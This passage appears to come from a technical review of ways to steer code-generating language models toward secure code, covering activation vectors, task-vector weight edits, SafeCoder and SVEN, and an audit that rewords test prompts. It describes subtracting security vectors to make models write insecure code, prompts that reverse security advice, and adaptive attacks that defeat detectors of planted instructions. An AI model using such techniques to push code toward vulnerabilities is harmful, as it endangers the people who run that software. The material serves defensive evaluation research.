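With both vectors, the vulnerability rate fell by an average of 26.1 points (26.9 in the abstract) and correctness rose by 7.5. Most of the gain came from two of the five weaknesses. For path traversal, the steered model was arguably worse than the original, because correctness fell by 11.5 points while security improved by 2.9.

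The table shows the method's best results, because Yan and Yao chose the strengths and the number of heads separately for each weakness, on the same questions they used for scoring. With settings chosen on other data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, improved on all five when steered with settings chosen on the test questions. Using the method in practice would also require knowing which weakness a request is likely to involve, because each weakness has its own vectors.

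Their overall score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of secure ones. This equals the share of programs that are both only if security and correctness are independent. For cross-site scripting, the original model was correct 90.2% of the time and secure 45.1% of the time, for a score of 40.7%. The share of programs that were both could be from 35.3% to 45.1%, and finding the exact figure would require checking both properties on each program.

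### One direction for many cryptographic mistakes

A single vector that works across weaknesses would be more practical. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, looked for one in code that uses cryptography. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten common mistakes such as predictable keys and outdated hash functions. The programs in each pair differ only in the choice that makes one insecure.

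The difference between the two programs' activations gives a vector for each repair. Repairs of the same mistake pointed in similar directions across languages, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Repairs of different mistakes in the same language were nearly perpendicular, at 0.10 to 0.13, but the repairs still had a small component in common. Lu and colleagues scaled every repair vector to the same length, since the largest were 14 to 22 times as long as the smallest, and then extracted the common direction as a single vector for all ten.

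Adding it raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 points in five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The share that were both secure and valid rose less, by 2 to 10 points. A program counted as valid if it parsed or compiled and made the required calls correctly. Lu and colleagues didn't run functional tests, so some valid programs may still do the wrong thing. In four of the five models, doubling the strength lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid.

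The evidence for transfer is good within cryptography. When the researchers rebuilt the direction without any examples of the target mistake or the target language, security still rose by 4.5 to 13.4 points. But all ten mistakes are poor choices in calls to cryptographic libraries, so the result provides little evidence on whether the direction would transfer to mistakes such as a missing bounds check or an SQL injection.

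### Is it easier to steer toward insecure code?

Anyone who can add a security vector can also subtract it, and several results suggest that subtraction has the larger effect. In Wendlinger and colleagues' multiple-choice test on Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the vector changed more answers than adding it. The pattern was less clear when the models wrote whole programs. When programs were scored on security alone, subtraction lowered scores more than addition raised them in four of the six models. When the programs also had to work, this was true of only two.

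The clearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues. Subtracting their vector lowered the share of secure programs by 11 to 29 percentage points, while adding it raised the share by 5 to 15. The loss exceeded the gain in all five models, partly because the models had more room to fall. Llama, for example, started at 62% secure, so it could gain 38 points or lose 62. Adding the vector achieved 40% of Llama's possible gain, and subtracting it caused 46% of the possible loss. After this adjustment, subtraction still has the larger effect in four models, and the two effects are equal at 18% in DeepSeek.

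SVEN's trained prefixes showed the opposite asymmetry in He and Vechev's main test, where the secure prefix had the larger effect. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on the method and model rather than being a general property of code models. As with SVEN's vulnerable prefix, the risk comes mainly from dishonest hosts and altered copies of open models.

### Changing the weights

Steering a model by changing its weights means nothing has to be added while it runs. SafeCoder, a 2024 successor to SVEN from the same group, fine-tunes a model on security fixes mixed with ordinary programming instructions. The three parts of its training objective reward useful answers to the ordinary instructions, make secure code more probable, and make the vulnerable versions less probable. According to Tessa and colleagues, the security data has only 465 samples but covers 23 weaknesses in six languages.

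Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tune two copies of a model instead, one toward secure code and the other toward vulnerable code. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned copy's weights and the original's:

τ_sec = W_sec − W_base

τ_insec = W_vul − W_base

Their method, SecVecCoder, combines the two:

W = W_base + τ_sec − θτ_insec

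The first two terms add up to W_sec, the copy trained on secure code. The last term subtracts the changes that training on vulnerable code produced, scaled by θ. For example, if one weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.60 in the secure copy and 0.42 in the vulnerable copy, then τ_sec is 0.10 and τ_insec is −0.08. With θ = 1.5, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.10 − 1.5 × (−0.08) = 0.72.

This works only if the two kinds of training move the weights in different directions. If the vulnerable copy's weight had been 0.58, both copies would have moved the same way, probably because both had learned something general about the programming tasks. The rule would then give 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.48, which cancels what the secure copy had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning had this problem, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77 between the two task vectors. Wang and colleagues therefore used a training method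 that focuses on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable versions differ, much as SVEN's masks do. The similarities fell to between −0.73 and 0.03.

They trained on the 803 pairs collected by He and Vechev, then tested on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks involving the same nine weaknesses. The table shows how often the first attempt was secure and also worked.

| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
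|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6% | 49.4% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

Task vectors did best on five of the six models. Both terms helped, since dropping τ_sec lowered scores by 8 points on average and dropping θτ_insec lowered them by 11. Training took under two hours of GPU time per model, compared with 7 to 17 hours for SafeCoder, and the finished models ran about as fast as the originals. On 12 tasks involving weaknesses that were not in the training data, the gains ranged from 2 to 39 points.

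The 96% for Qwen should be read with some caution. Wang and colleagues chose θ = 1.5 because it gave the best average on the same 17 tasks, which favours their method. With so few tasks, each counts for almost six percentage points. They used only the benchmark's standard prompts, so it's unknown whether the improvement would hold if the prompts were worded differently.

SafeCoder raised the joint rate for all six models in this study, but it did much worse in Wendlinger and colleagues' tests. There, fine-tuning CodeLlama 7B with SafeCoder cut the share of working programs from 68% to 35%, and the share that were both secure and working from 42% to 25%. One likely reason is the form of the tasks. SafeCoder trains models to answer instructions, and Wang and colleagues phrased each task as an instruction, whereas Wendlinger and colleagues gave the models unfinished code to continue. The base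 models differed too. On Mistral, SafeCoder reached 49.0%, almost the same as SCS-Code's 48.7%. (The paper's comparison table lists only 42% for SCS-Code on Mistral, but that row repeats the results for unsteered CodeLlama.)

### Rewording the prompts

In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues published an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the test prompts and checked whether the code stayed secure. One rewrite turned the comments into informal questions a beginner might ask. Another reversed any security advice, so an instruction to check inputs became an instruction not to check them.

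They first used each method's own test. SVEN's security rate on CodeGen 2.7B started at 93.7% and fell by 9 points with the beginner's questions and by 13 with the reversed advice. SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 86.3% and 80.6%, respectively. PromSec's rose from 88% to between 90% and 98%, possibly because harder prompts triggered more rounds of repair. PromSec's test measured security with only one analyser, Bandit.

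SVEN's loss seems to have come more from unfamiliar wording than from bad advice. With the vulnerable prefix attached, reversing the security advice raised the rate of secure code from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model had only been following the new comments, the rate should have fallen. Both prefixes seem to lose some of their influence when the prompt looks different from usual.

The audit's best-known results come from a stricter test on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with unit tests for both functionality and security. Each program was also checked with CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, and Tessa and colleagues say they counted a program as a success only if all the checks agreed. The percentages are out of all the programs each method should have produced.

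| Method | Passed CodeQL | Did not work | Secure and working | With beginner's questions | With reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 15.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% |

With the original prompts, only 7% to 15.5% of the code was both secure and working, and rewording them raised that rate in two of the six comparisons. The claim that rewording made the rate "collapse to 3 to 17%", which comes from the last two columns, therefore overstates the effect. The low rate with the original prompts was the larger problem.

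The claim that static analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21 is based on comparing the share of programs that passed CodeQL with the share that passed the unit tests. For SafeCoder, these were 64.8% and 3.0%. The comparison is a harsh criticism of CodeQL, which doesn't check whether a program works, but a fair criticism of papers that report a CodeQL score as if it measured useful code.

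The audit also reports that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but these are percentages of all expected outputs, including cases where the model wrote nothing. Of the programs the models did write, 50% to 60% did not work. In one case, the task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec produced a script that creates a strong key but doesn't define the function, so it failed the tests. Software that calls the function would also fail, but this mistake is much easier to fix than a security flaw.

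### The audit's own limits

The joint results include no unhardened models, so they can't show whether hardening made the code better or worse. SVEN ran on CodeGen and PromSec relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo, old models that would fail many of the tasks with or without hardening. In Wang and colleagues' tests on newer models, SVEN and SafeCoder produced secure, working code 49% to 79% of the time. Those tasks were closer to the methods' training data, and the tests checked security only with CodeQL, so the true rate probably lies between the two studies' results.

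The tests of SVEN and SafeCoder used only 67 of the 180 tasks, all of them in Python, although both methods also train on other languages.

Requiring every judge to agree that a program is secure makes the results depend on the strictest judge. GPT-4o flagged 72% of SVEN's expected outputs as insecure, while CodeQL flagged 13%. If many of GPT-4o's flags are false positives, the rule rejects many secure programs.

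The audit's joint rates are also inconsistent with its rule. A program that satisfies every judge must pass the unit tests, so the joint rate can't exceed the unit-test rate. But the audit reports a joint rate of 10.2% and a unit-test rate of 3.0% for SafeCoder, and the other two methods have the same problem. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint rates almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts alone, which suggests that the calculation left out the unit tests.

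The unit-test results are easier to interpret than the audit's joint rates and better support its main conclusion. Depending on the method, 3.0% to 13.3% of outputs passed with the original prompts, but only 1.3% to 4.8% passed after rewording. PromSec no longer appears to resist rewording, since its pass rate fell from 13.3% to 4.8% with the beginner's questions and to 3.1% with the reversed advice.

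Some of the decline for SVEN and SafeCoder came from missing answers. With the beginner's questions, SafeCoder produced 46% of the expected programs, down from 73%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in its joint rate. Missing programs make a model less helpful, but they aren't evidence that the prompts led it to write vulnerable code.

### What a sound test needs

The most important comparison is with the same model before hardening, on the same tasks and with the same prompts. Without this baseline, the model's original ability can be mistaken for the effect of the defence. The test must also check whether each program is both secure and working. Pass@k can measure this if only samples that meet both conditions count as successes. Empty answers should stay in the total, but the results should list them separately from broken and vulnerable programs because each problem needs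 a different fix.

The tool used to guide hardening should not be the only one used to evaluate the result. Einstein and colleagues' prompts would be more convincing if exploits or a second analyser confirmed the improvement. When evaluation methods disagree, publishing each method's results and having people check a sample is more informative than a single combined score. Researchers should also choose settings such as α and θ on separate tasks before looking at the test results.

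The test should include tasks phrased both as instructions and as unfinished code, and weaknesses that the training data didn't cover. It should also include two groups of rewordings. The first should keep the meaning of the request, because a secure model shouldn't become less secure when a beginner asks. The second should contain hostile text, with a stated rule for what the model should do when a comment asks for insecure code. The reversed advice in Tessa and colleagues' audit belongs in the second group, since a model that follows it may be doing what the developer appears to want.

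Fixed rewordings are still a mild test. Detectors of planted instructions did well against fixed attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to them, and hardened models could have the same problem. A harder test would run a query-only search like INSEC's separately against the hardened model and the original, with the same budget for each, and compare how much insecure code they write.
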